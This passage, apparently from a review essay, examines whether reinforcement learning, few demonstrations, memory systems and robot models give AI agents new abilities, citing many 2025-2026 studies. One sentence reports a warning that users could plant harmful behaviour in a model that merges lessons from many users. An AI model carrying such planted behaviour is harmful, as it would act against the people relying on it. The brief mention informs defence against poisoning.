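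Yuan and colleagues also argue that pass@k studies used tasks on which the untrained model already did well given enough attempts, which left little room for new abilities to show. In the 2025 ProRL project, Liu and colleagues claimed that long reinforcement learning made some problems solvable that the starting model had failed despite extensive sampling. However, ProRL's model is one of the two small models that training made worse at large k in the stricter test. Both findings can be true, since a model can improve on some kinds of problem while getting worse at competition mathematics.

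In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided much of this uncertainty by designing an artificial task in which they could check every step. Their model learned rules for shortening strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, and got a reward only if that letter was right. They made the harder problems too long to solve one rule at a time within that limit. The pretrained model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest problems. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

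It did so by merging rules. For example, it learned to turn "bae" directly into "a" without first writing "bc", a step it had never seen in pretraining. These merged steps began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered the single steps by about 12,500, so they might not have shown up in a shorter run. The pretrained model already knew every rule and might have solved more of the problems if it had been allowed longer answers. Further training gave it a faster procedure built from those rules, which is a large part of what people mean by skill.

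Agents may benefit more from further training than models that answer in one go, because the result of one action can show them what to do next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model to answer questions that take two searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test questions, the reinforcement-trained agent solved 81, the one without further training solved 77, and one trained on 200 demonstrations solved 73.

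The rise from 77 to 81 is weak evidence of new ability, though Zhai and colleagues take it as proof. After training, the agent solved five questions it had failed before and failed one it had solved, and six coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. The untrained agent may also have been able to solve some of those five, since a question it answers correctly 1% of the time has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts. Zhai and colleagues themselves found that training mostly made the agent use its more successful existing strategies more often. The comparison with training on demonstrations is firmer, because the reinforcement-trained agent solved nine questions that the imitator failed and failed only one that the imitator solved. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gives broader support for new ability, because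 trained agents outperformed their starting models at large numbers of attempts across several models, tasks and training methods.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests that the effect of further training depends on what the model can already do. If the model sometimes produces a complete solution, rewards make that solution more common. If it can do each part but never the whole, it needs practice at combining them. If it lacks one of the parts, someone has to teach it that part first. Qu tested this only on artificial tasks with three small models, but it fits the results above. It also explains how Yue and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues could both be right, since their models started with different abilities. None of these studies tested a frontier model, and frontier developers train on rewards at a much larger scale.

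### Seventy-eight demonstrations

If a model already has most of a skill, a few examples may be enough to bring it out. *LIMI* (2025) makes the best-known claim of this kind for agents. It fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a large open model, on 78 carefully chosen demonstrations, and the model then averaged 57.2% across tests of tool use, coding and scientific computing. Control versions of GLM-4.5 trained on other collections scored 40.9% with 10,000 coding examples, 33.7% with 7,610 web examples, and 39.2% with 260 examples from a third collection.

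The researchers conclude that careful selection matters more than quantity. The controls show that more examples don't guarantee a better agent, but the collections also differ in subject and style, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either selection or quantity. The version trained on 260 examples did about as well as the one trained on 10,000, which suggests that the content of the examples matters a great deal. A better control would use 78 examples drawn at random from the pool that supplied the chosen ones, or add several hundred more of the same quality. The number of examples is also a misleading measure of the amount of training data, because one demonstration can run to hundreds of actions.

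The starting model matters even more, because GLM-4.5's developer had already trained it extensively for coding and agent work. The 78 demonstrations probably taught it when to use skills it already had and how to keep going through a long task. The result is good evidence that a few examples can close such a gap in a well-prepared model, but it doesn't show that 78 examples could turn a model that had only been pretrained into an agent.

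### Why rewards teach slowly when success is rare

Demonstrations show a model what to do, but a pass/fail reward only tells it whether an attempt worked. The most information such a reward can carry, on average, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per episode, where an episode is one complete attempt and p is the chance of success. At 50% this is 1 bit. At 1% it is about 0.08 bits, because the model nearly always fails and another failure reveals little. The first success takes 100 attempts on average, and there is a 37% chance that the first 100 contain none.

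Common training methods make this problem concrete. Yue, Krishnamurthy, Zhai and their colleagues all used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at the same problem, eight in these studies. Each attempt receives an advantage,

A = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r,

where r is its reward. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the group teaches nothing.

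| Chance of success | Average attempts to first success | Most bits per episode | Groups of eight with both a success and a failure | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.00 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.47 | 57% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.08 | 7.7% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.0015 | 0.08% | 2.5% |

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. He estimates that a model can learn about 3 bits of information from each token of text during most of pretraining. It can learn at most 1 bit from an episode of reinforcement learning, which may run to 10,000 tokens for a hard mathematics problem or a million for a long software task. For the longest tasks, reinforcement learning therefore provides roughly a millionth as much information for the same amount of computation.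 Ord expects the gains to be narrower as a result, with models improving on the tasks developers train them on and much less on others.

The evidence on that prediction is mixed. In the study by Zhai and colleagues, the agent solved 84 out of 100 mathematics problems both before and after training on searches. But Yuan and colleagues found that skill at combining functions carried over to a different task.

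In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also estimates from OpenAI's results that a developer needs 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computation when it answers. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that such estimates rest on little data. The argument about bits doesn't explain this estimate either, since a fixed handicap would make all reinforcement learning inefficient without making each further gain require more training.

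Ord acknowledges that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some information is far more useful than the rest. A model that already has two methods needs very little information to learn which one suits a kind of problem, as the arithmetic experiment showed. The exact wording of a careless online comment contains much more information but is nearly useless. Low information per episode is therefore a much smaller obstacle to selecting an existing skill than to learning a new one.

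Developers can also get more information from each episode, for example by giving partial credit. The accountants' test described earlier graded the law firm's task on 24 criteria, and reporting each result separately could in principle provide up to 24 bits of information instead of 1. In practice the criteria overlap, so the gain is smaller, and someone has to write and check them. Partial credit also helps when complete success almost never happens, because training can still reward a model for improving from 3 criteria met to 5.

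A model can learn from demonstrations without waiting for a first success. In the bandit experiments, imitating a good strategy taught more than rewards did. But imitation can narrow what a model tries. Over 64 attempts at a question, Zhai and colleagues' untrained agent averaged about 40 different series of searches, while the one trained on demonstrations averaged about 15. It often makes sense to combine the two methods, using demonstrations to make success possible and rewards to make it reliable.

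A model can also learn from its failures. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and a certain invalid step appears in one of the two successes (50%) and five of the six failures (83%). Rejection fine-tuning, a simpler method that copies only successful attempts, would teach the model that step along with the rest of the successful attempt. GRPO would make the step less likely because it is more common among the failures. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that learning from failures explained much of the difference between the two methods. Both models tried many shortcuts, but the one trained only on successes kept using invalid ones. A model can learn from failures in this way only if at least one attempt in the group succeeds.

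### When the gap is cheap to close, and when it is dear

A model that books the insurance correctly in one attempt out of ten is well placed to learn. More than half of its groups of eight attempts contain both a success and a failure, so ordinary reinforcement learning has plenty of successes and failures to compare, and a few good demonstrations may work as well. For a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, 10,000 groups would produce only about eight with a success. Someone who tried each model once could find them equally incapable.

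Between these cases, the outcome can depend on luck. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that small models learned a new action either thoroughly or hardly at all, depending on how many groups of attempts were likely to contain a success with it. Near the threshold number of groups, identical training could produce either result. Continuing a stalled run, or showing the model the same problems again, worked better than starting over. These models had at most 85 million weights, so the threshold won't carry over to large models, but a developer could still estimate how many groups are likely to contain a success before paying for a long run.

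The cost also depends on how quickly someone can tell whether an attempt worked. In a test copy of the ledger program, a developer can run thousands of month-ends at once and compare each with the correct books. At a 1% success rate and a million tokens per attempt, the first success would take about 100 million tokens on average, which is affordable. At the company itself, 100 month-ends take more than eight years, and an auditor may not find a misplaced $12,000 until the following year. Simulation removes that delay only when someone can specify the correct result in advance. For other work, such as deciding whether a director's report counts as a donor's authorisation, developers need demonstrations or corrections from people who know the work.

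## Keeping what is learned on the job

Training on thousands of practice month-ends before release may teach a model to treat prepaid costs correctly at most companies, but it won't teach the model that this company's insurer bills a year ahead. Nobody has published that fact, and the model can't infer it from how insurers usually bill. Local facts can also change after training ends. If the company moves in June to an insurer that bills monthly, a model that has learned only February's lesson will get July's entry wrong. An agent therefore has to learn such facts at the company, keep them until the next month-end, and notice when they stop being true.

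### What familiarity is worth

A small comparison by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, suggests how much this kind of knowledge helps people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR took real issues from one of its own code repositories and timed both the staff who maintained it and skilled outside contractors. It has times from both groups for four issues.

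| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | Ready to use |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | Needed minor changes first |
| 9-2 | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | Ready to use |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | Usable, with small flaws |

METR describes this as a 5- to 18-fold difference. In total, the maintainers took 35 minutes and the contractors almost six hours.

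Four issues from a single repository are too few to give a precise figure, and the ratios reflect more than familiarity with the code. The contractors often lacked general knowledge of the tools, such as that DVC is a program for tracking versions of data. On short tasks in METR's other tests, contractors spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which a maintainer would hardly need to do.

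The models METR tried on these issues, all from 2024, knew the tools but struggled instead with the codebase as a whole. In about 30 attempts, none of them completed issue 11, which only required adding simple comments to ten files. The contractors' times predicted the models' success better than the maintainers' times did.

This affects how to read METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares that human to a new hire or a freelance contractor. If the ratios above held generally, a task rated at two hours would take an insider between 6 and 21 minutes.

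### Four places to keep a lesson

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, writes each step of learning as

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ).

Here θ is the model's weights, s is everything the harness keeps outside them, e is the new experience, and U is the update rule. Most current agents leave θ unchanged and update only s, which can hold the whole session, a set of notes, or records and programs that the agent fetches when it needs them. Counting the weights, an agent could keep February's lesson about the insurer in four places.

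| Place | Contents | Recall | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | Everything the agent has seen and written | The model reads it at every step | Grows with every token | It fills up, and accuracy can fall on long inputs |
| Written notes | A summary in the model's words | The harness adds the notes to the next session | Low | The summary leaves out a detail or a condition |
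| Records and code | Past sessions, documents, working programs | A search selects a few, or the agent runs a program | Cheap storage, plus a search each time | The search misses the right record or returns a misleading one |
| Weights | Changes to the model's numbers | Automatic | Training, and often a separate copy to run | New training overwrites old skills or teaches errors |

The context loses the least information but takes up the most memory. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, uses 320 kilobytes of working memory per token. At that rate, a million tokens would need 320 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes needed for the model's weights. Newer designs compress this memory, but it still grows with the length of the session.

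Notes are far smaller because they leave out most of the session. After February's close, the agent might write that this insurer's invoices cover twelve months. If a later revision shortens the note to "insurance invoices cover twelve months", the agent will apply it to the new insurer's monthly bill in July.

Stored records avoid that loss, but the agent has to find the right one. A search for the new insurer's name in July would not bring up the old insurer's invoice, though in this case the agent is better off without it. An agent can also store a lesson as code. *Learning on the Job* (2026) traces this approach to Voyager, an earlier system that built a library of programs for skills it had worked out, much as Schema kept its program for sliding on ice. A program that spreads a bill over twelve months will do so reliably, but it does not check whether the next bill covers twelve months.

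Changing the weights requires no search, but it can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what the same weights encoded before. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, describes two workarounds. Developers can mix old training data in with the new, or use low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. The extra weights take up about as much memory as a short phone video, but they suit small adjustments better than large new skills.

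Personal weights can also be expensive to run. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel estimates that a provider uses its hardware efficiently only when more than 2,400 sequences run through the same weights at once. So one person with a private, fully retrained copy might use computing power 100 times less efficiently than a large group sharing one copy. Adapters would avoid much of this inefficiency.

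Errors are harder to remove from weights than from notes. An accountant who reads a false note about the insurer can delete it, but nobody can locate the same claim in a model's weights. Patel also warns that if a developer merges lessons from many users into one model, some users could plant harmful behaviour in it.

### Do later tasks go better?

An agent's scores may rise over a series of tasks because the later tasks happen to be easier. To rule this out, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system through the same tasks with its memory intact and again with a fresh start every time. They define the gain from memory as

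gain = (r_memory − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh),

where r_memory and r_fresh are the average rewards in the two conditions and r_max is the highest possible average. A system that scores 0.2 when it starts fresh and 0.6 with memory, out of a possible 1, has captured half of the available improvement.

One of the benchmark's six subjects resembles the ledger example. The agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews whose tables and columns have obscure names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent can explore with up to 15 queries per question, and earns more if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

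Memory helped all twelve systems tested. The table shows the gains for the three models that ran both with their full history and with their own notes.

| Model | Full history in context | Own notes | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | Claude Code 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | Mem0 20.2%, Codex 14.6%, ACE 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | – |

Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE keeps a playbook of lessons that it updates after each task. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems, but their results support this less clearly than they suggest. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched the full history at the same cost, about $18 a run. Gemini did slightly better with notes than with the full history, though the difference was within the margin of error.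 ACE cost much more, about $63 a run, and gained less. Each series also has only tens of tasks, which favours keeping everything, whereas the full history from years of work would not fit in the model's context.

The improvement also varied by subject. With the best system, sales forecasts were better by the third task and stayed better, and the agent's map of occupied radio channels improved steadily. Memory made almost no difference in poker, programming and the disease studies, and in the database task it mainly prevented complete failures. Agents often held on to an early wrong belief even after feedback contradicted it, which is how an agent would misbook the new insurer's bill. These models date from April 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

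In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, gave it the correct solutions, and had it write down lessons from the puzzles. It still solved all 19 when it wrote the lessons in one pass, but its accuracy fell to 53% within ten rounds when it revised its notes after every puzzle.

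The drop from 100% probably overstates the harm, because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had already got right, perhaps sometimes by luck. They also ran the test ten times on 33 puzzles that the model could solve at least some of the time. Its average accuracy on these was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of revision and 38.5% after ten, which is still a large loss given that the notes were based on correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues found that the model merged lessons from dissimilar puzzles and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, as in the shortened note about insurance.

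More capable agents with full control of their own memory did better, but their gains also faded. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40% without memory, peaked at 58%, and was at 48% after 400 steps. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80%, then fell to 68%. Some decline from a peak is expected, since the peak is the highest of several measurements, but GPT-5.5 finished 10 points below its score without memory. The original records held up better than summaries. In a related test, agents that could choose what to store mostly kept the raw examples and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise every time.

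It also matters which tasks share a memory. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had an agent repair code over 12 rounds, with the same families of tasks recurring. An agent that stored its lessons by family scored an average of 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory, and 0.063 higher than one with a single memory for all tasks. Sharing one memory was slightly worse than never updating it, because a lesson from one family could mislead the agent in another.

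Other tests show clearer benefits. In *SEPM* (2026), adding an existing memory system called G-Memory raised the scores of agent teams from 54.9 to 64.2 on coding and from 62.4 to 74.3 on research tasks. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cites several other benchmarks in which stored memory failed to help or did harm. In one, the harm became visible only when researchers controlled how often earlier lessons applied to later tasks.

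*Continual Learning Exam* comes closest to ordinary office work, but it can't show whether memory helps. It has 120 series of five professional assignments each. In one series, the agent lists the bug fixes missing from an older processor design, then needs that list to patch the design and later to review security. The agent keeps its memory throughout a series and must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of all assignments when it could revise once after feedback, and finished 28 of the 120 series.

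Opus 5 passed 86% of the assignments it reached at the first level, then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% at the later levels. Later assignments are harder because they have more grading criteria, but the agent reached them only in series where it was already doing well. *Continual Learning Exam* does not compare these results with those of the same agent with its memory wiped before each series, but proposes this as a further test.

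### The saxophone argument

Patel thinks that better notes will not solve the problem. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, the August 2026 version of his argument, he imagines a student who tries to play the saxophone for the first time, writes down what she learned, and leaves. The next student has never played either, but reads the notes before trying and then adds to them. Patel argues that even an endless line of students could not produce a text that would let a beginner play well on the first attempt. He thinks an AI agent that passes notes from one session to the next is in the same position and will not match people at whole jobs.

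The argument resembles Ryle's point about the chess player who knows every maxim and still plays badly. It is strongest for skills that a model can't perform even with complete instructions, and much weaker for facts, since a model that already knows how to spread a cost needs only one accurate line about the insurer. A model is also less of a beginner than the saxophone student, because it starts each session with everything from pretraining and post-training. It can also leave behind working code that later sessions can run instead of learning the skill.

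*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) offers some evidence that written lessons can help even with physical tasks. An agent practised robot tasks, built up a memory of lessons, and then used that memory unchanged in 510 test episodes. It succeeded in 81.7% of them on average, and did at least as well as direct control on 25 of 26 tasks. Part of this success came from replaying stored positions. On the seven tasks with a fixed layout, about two thirds of the points the agent moved to were within a centimetre of a stored coordinate. But the figure was only 19% on most of the tasks where the layout changed, and on two of those tasks the agent stored no coordinates at all and still succeeded 85% and 90% of the time. The evidence is still limited, because a coordinate is much easier to write down than a physical skill such as breath control.

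In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel also presents the best reply to his argument. Many employees need six months before they are worth their pay. If a model's context could hold all six months, it would have the full record of its practice, so it would not need notes or changes to its weights. The results of Asawa and colleagues partly support this, since the largest gain in their tests came from a full history.

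Patel presents this as the optimists' case and rejects it. He argues that an ever-growing context would take too much memory, and that the lessons would never improve the underlying model. He also suspects that skill at short sessions may not carry over to long ones. He cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models may get worse when developers serve them at context lengths longer than those used in training. He also believes people learn by compressing experience into general intuitions, which keeping a complete transcript doesn't do.

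The memory objection may weaken with time, since Patel himself says researchers already have several promising ways to shrink the stored context. The claim about compression rests mostly on an analogy with people. The experiments of Zhang and colleagues show that current models compress experience badly when they write it down as text, but not whether compressing it into weights would work better.

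### Writing lessons into the weights

Patel concludes that what a model learns on the job has to be trained into its weights, but he accepts that ordinary training needs far more data than one workplace supplies. His example of a system that already learns from use is Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers. It learns from more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective of predicting which edits users will accept.

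One proposed way to learn from less data is on-policy self-distillation, which uses the model's in-context learning to create a training signal. Suppose that the agent has worked out the insurer's billing in a long session. A "teacher" copy of the model keeps the record of that session in its context, and a "student" copy does not. The student attempts a similar entry, and at each token the method compares two predictions:

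student: p(next token | task, output so far)
teacher: p(next token | session record, task, output so far).

If the teacher gives "prepaid" a probability of 90% and the student gives it 20%, training raises the student's probability. After enough adjustments, the student should book the entry correctly without the record. The method needs no grader, and unlike a pass/fail reward, it provides information at every token. Because the student learns from its own attempts, this training should change less of what it already knows than training it to copy the session transcript would.

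The student can learn only what the teacher picked up in context. If the agent left the session with a false belief about the insurer, training would copy that belief into the weights. The teacher's predictions also become less useful once the student has made a mistake, because the rest of the attempt builds on that mistake. Patel mentions a possible remedy, in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from the first error onward, but gives no measurements of how much the model learns or forgets under either method.

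Patel also suggests that a model could build a simulation of its workplace and practise there, which he calls dreaming. He cites EfficientZero, a game-playing system that would probably beat a human novice after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, because it played dozens of simulated games for each step in the real one. He considers this much more speculative for ordinary work. The ledger program would be fairly easy to simulate, but the agent would have to supply the insurer's billing terms itself, and if it had them wrong, it would practise the wrong entry thousands of times.

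Other researchers are redesigning models so that they can keep learning. The publication Transformer describes two such projects from Google. Titans adds a small memory network that updates its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning updates some layers quickly to absorb new information and others slowly to preserve the old. HOPE, a model built on Nested Learning, did better than standard designs on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and Google did not test whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

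Asawa and colleagues did not test any system that updates its weights, so we don't yet know whether one would beat a model with its full history in context. Their comparison with a fresh start would work for such systems too, but researchers would also have to retest older skills after each update to see what the model had forgotten. In the ledger example, they would check July's insurance entry along with the payroll, tax and sales entries that the model could already handle in January.

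## Physical action: robots and laboratory work

A ledger program records an entry exactly as the agent submits it, no matter how long the agent takes to decide. But a robot that has chosen the right cup still has to place its gripper around the cup, squeeze hard enough to hold it without crushing it, and react if it slips. Text describes such movements poorly, so one would expect pretraining to help least with them.

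### From images to motor commands

Many current robots run on vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers start with a model that has learned from images and text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. At each step t, the VLA receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "open the fridge door". It produces a short sequence of motor commands, called an action chunk:

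(aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₕ) ~ π(· | images, joint positions, instruction).

The approach goes back to Google's RT-2, which Brohan and colleagues published in 2023. RT-2 output motor commands as tokens, the way a language model outputs words. It could use what it had learned from web data to pick out a rock as an improvised hammer. But it learned no new movements from that data, and could only apply the movements in its robot data to new objects and goals.

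*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design from the company Physical Intelligence. A vision-language model with 4 billion weights interprets the scene, and a smaller network turns that interpretation into a chunk of 50 commands. The smaller network starts with random numbers and refines them in five steps, which lets it commit to one of several good movements instead of averaging them. If half the demonstrations go around a bottle on the left and half on the right, a model that learned their average would hit the bottle. On most of the company's robots, 50 commands cover one second, and the robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before it switches to a new chunk based on fresh images.

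The two parts can fail separately. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot with four objects in front of it and six possible tasks, so that only the instruction showed which task to do. The ordinary VLA made the same motion whatever the instruction and never succeeded, although its language model could tell the instructions apart, which is a physical version of the knowing-doing gap. The paper reports 50% success with familiar instructions and 40% with reworded ones after a change to how the controller used the language model.

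A model can also choose the wrong object. *APT* (2026) reports that π0.5, Physical Intelligence's 2025 model, often confused unfamiliar objects of similar colour, such as an aubergine and a grape. In other cases, the movement goes wrong. *VLaRL* (2026) left a VLA's weights unchanged and added a second network, trained in simulation, that makes small corrections to its motor commands. With objects the second network had not seen in training, success rose from 16 to 23 out of 40 trials at pushing blocks, and from 22 to 25 at stacking cups. The original model still chose which object to move, so any real gain came from better movement, but these differences are small enough to be partly luck.

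### New homes, objects and bodies

Ai and colleagues gave π0.7 sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. It followed more of the instructions than the company's earlier models did. Across all their tests, success rates were often above 90% on tasks from the training data and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

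In their most impressive result, π0.7 folded shirts with the UR5e, a pair of robot arms for which the company had collected no shirt-folding data. Most of that data came from smaller, lighter robots. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time, while ten expert operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, managed 80.6% by remote control. The model also changed its technique. Operators of the small robots usually tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped it from directly above, which suits the larger arms better.

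Step-by-step instructions can also extend what the robot does. Asking π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer did not work, but a person could talk it through the task with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The team then trained a second model to give those instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person. Unlike Patel's saxophone student, the robot could already perform the separate movements, so the instructions only had to put them in order. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure which tasks were new to the robot, because their training data is so large and varied.

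Other teams trained their models on a small amount of data for each task before testing them. *H-VLA* (2026) used a two-armed robot to pick up bottles, pass one between its hands and lift a pot. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) tested four complex, dexterous tasks. *LM-X* (2026) tested seven tasks on four robot bodies that were rare or absent in its earlier training. All three compared their model with π0.5.

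| Test | What was new | Training for the task | Success | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai and colleagues | Body, for folding shirts | None on that body | 80% | – |
| *H-VLA* | Positions | 50 demonstrations per task | 83% | 31% |
| *H-VLA* | Scenes and objects | 50 demonstrations per task | 66% | 50% |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Tasks | Under 10 hours per task on average | 75% | 40% |
| *LM-X* | Tasks, on rare or new bodies | Same demonstrations for each model | 73.5% | 36.4% |

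Each team tested its own model on tasks it had chosen, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. In the *H-VLA* comparison, π0.5 did worse when objects were in new positions than when the scene or the objects were new. We would expect this if pretraining helps more with recognising things than with reaching them. But there is no common scale for comparing how new a position is with how new an object is, and H-VLA showed the opposite pattern.

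The small amounts of data in the table don't include the models' extensive earlier training. Xiaomi's model first trained on over 100,000 hours of recordings of people doing tasks with handheld grippers, which is about 50 years of full-time work for one person. It then trained on about 10,000 more hours, mostly from the company's own robots, to adapt to robot arms and ordinary instructions. In tests with up to 20,000 hours of the gripper data, adding data reduced the model's errors more than adding weights did. Xiaomi concludes that the main bottleneck is data, and robot data takes far more effort to collect than text.

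### Working out how to use a new tool

A person who needs to hook a keyring off a peg can use a coat hanger, a bent fork or an umbrella handle. They can switch between tools because they understand which part of each one to use and how to hold it against the object. *A²-VLA* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to look for this part with a vision-language-action model (VLA), based on π0.5, to move the arm.

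The researchers set three tasks: moving a keyring between pegs, cutting through sand and putting the cut portion in a bowl, and lifting a plate from a rack to a higher level. For each task, people demonstrated 5 to 12 tools by remote control, ten times each. GPT-6 Astra reconstructed the scenes in a physics simulator, compared the tools, and wrote a procedure for finding the part of a tool that performs the task. It described that part with twelve numbers. Three give its position, six give the line it lies along, and three give a further direction, such as the way a hook opens. The six numbers are the distinct entries of the matrix t tᵀ, where t is a vector along the edge. This matrix is the same for t and −t, so a straight edge gets the same description from either end.

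To test a description, the system adapts a successful movement to another tool in simulation. It searches for arm positions q′₀, q′₁, … that minimise

Σₜ L_align(f_new(q′ₜ), f_old,ₜ) + L_smooth(q′).

The first term is small when the new tool's working part follows the same path as the old tool's, and the second penalises jerky movement. In one case, the first part the agent chose never entered the ring. The second part was tilted forward, and the ring slid off as the arm lifted it. The third held the ring, so the agent revised its procedure to choose a flat or slightly hollow part near the tip and keep it level.

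When the robot gets an unfamiliar tool, the agent examines it with depth cameras, rebuilds it in simulation and repeats these tests. It then passes the twelve numbers to the VLA, which learned during training to use such numbers along with the camera images. The table shows average success over the three tasks on the real robot.

| Method | Tools from the demonstrations | New tools |
|---|---|---|
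| π0.5 without a description of the tool | 22.0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra moving the arm itself | 26.7% | 25.0% |
| A²-VLA without revision in simulation | 35.3% | 22.0% |
| A²-VLA | 46.0% | 35.3% |
| VLA with descriptions supplied by people | 54.0% | 47.3% |

A²-VLA raised success on new tools from 4.7% to 35.3% without any demonstrations of those tools. Revising the description in simulation accounts for 13 points of the gain. The robot still failed in almost two thirds of its attempts. Most of those failures had little to do with understanding the tool, since success rose by only 12 points, to 47.3%, when people supplied the description. That was not far below the 54.0% for familiar tools. The remaining difficulty was getting the arm to do what the description implied. Zhou and colleagues report that the agent's descriptions led to success on new tools 86.1% of the time in simulation, where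 a planner controlled the arm.

The agent also did better when the demonstrations covered a wider variety of tools. When it had studied only one tool for the ring task, its success rate in simulation averaged 56.2%, ranging from 0% with some new tools to 100% with others. When it had studied five, the average was 81.3%, and the lowest rate for any tool was 78.7%. The method works only when the robot can use the new tool with much the same movement as the old one.

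### Can a computer-use agent operate a body?

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) argue in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* that robotics may not need its own kind of model. If software shows a robot's surroundings on a screen and provides buttons to control the robot, an agent that can operate ordinary programs can operate the robot. They entered one such agent, running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, in four workshop competitions at ECCV, a computer vision conference, and changed only this software from one competition to the next. The agent placed first, second, third and sixth.

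These are good results for an agent that nobody had tuned for the competitions, but the tasks involve no motor control. In the first-place entry, the agent moved a virtual camera through a scan of a room and clicked on the part that a person would touch, such as a drawer handle. In the second-place entry, it clicked on objects in a video, and specialised models inside the software then traced their outlines. In the other two competitions, the agent had to find a destination. In one, it moved between fixed viewpoints by clicking on exits. In the other, it moved with keys or buttons, and 87.3% of its journeys ended within three metres of the target, which counted as success.

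In all four competitions, the scene stayed the same while the agent computed its next action, and nothing could slip, fall over or push back. They therefore test recognition, exploration and choosing a goal, which are the parts of physical work that pretraining already helps with.

In their other experiment, Aggarwal and Welleck trained Qwen3.5, an ordinary vision-language model with 9 billion weights, to write motor commands as text for two simulated arms handling a gift box. After 1,000 demonstrations, it succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 59% for π0.5 trained on the same data. This is evidence that a robot model may not need a special network for movement, at least in a simple simulation. Because the researchers trained Qwen3.5 on the task itself, they would have to compare it with a similar model that had no computer-use training to test whether skill with computers carries over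 to arms.

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested the transfer more directly in *Claude plays robotics*, giving general-purpose models control of simulated robots in several ways. When the models directed the movements of a robot arm's gripper themselves, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. No model could get a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor. For legged robots, the researchers paused the simulator to give the models time to respond, because balancing in real time takes about 83 commands a second and the models produced fewer than one every two seconds.

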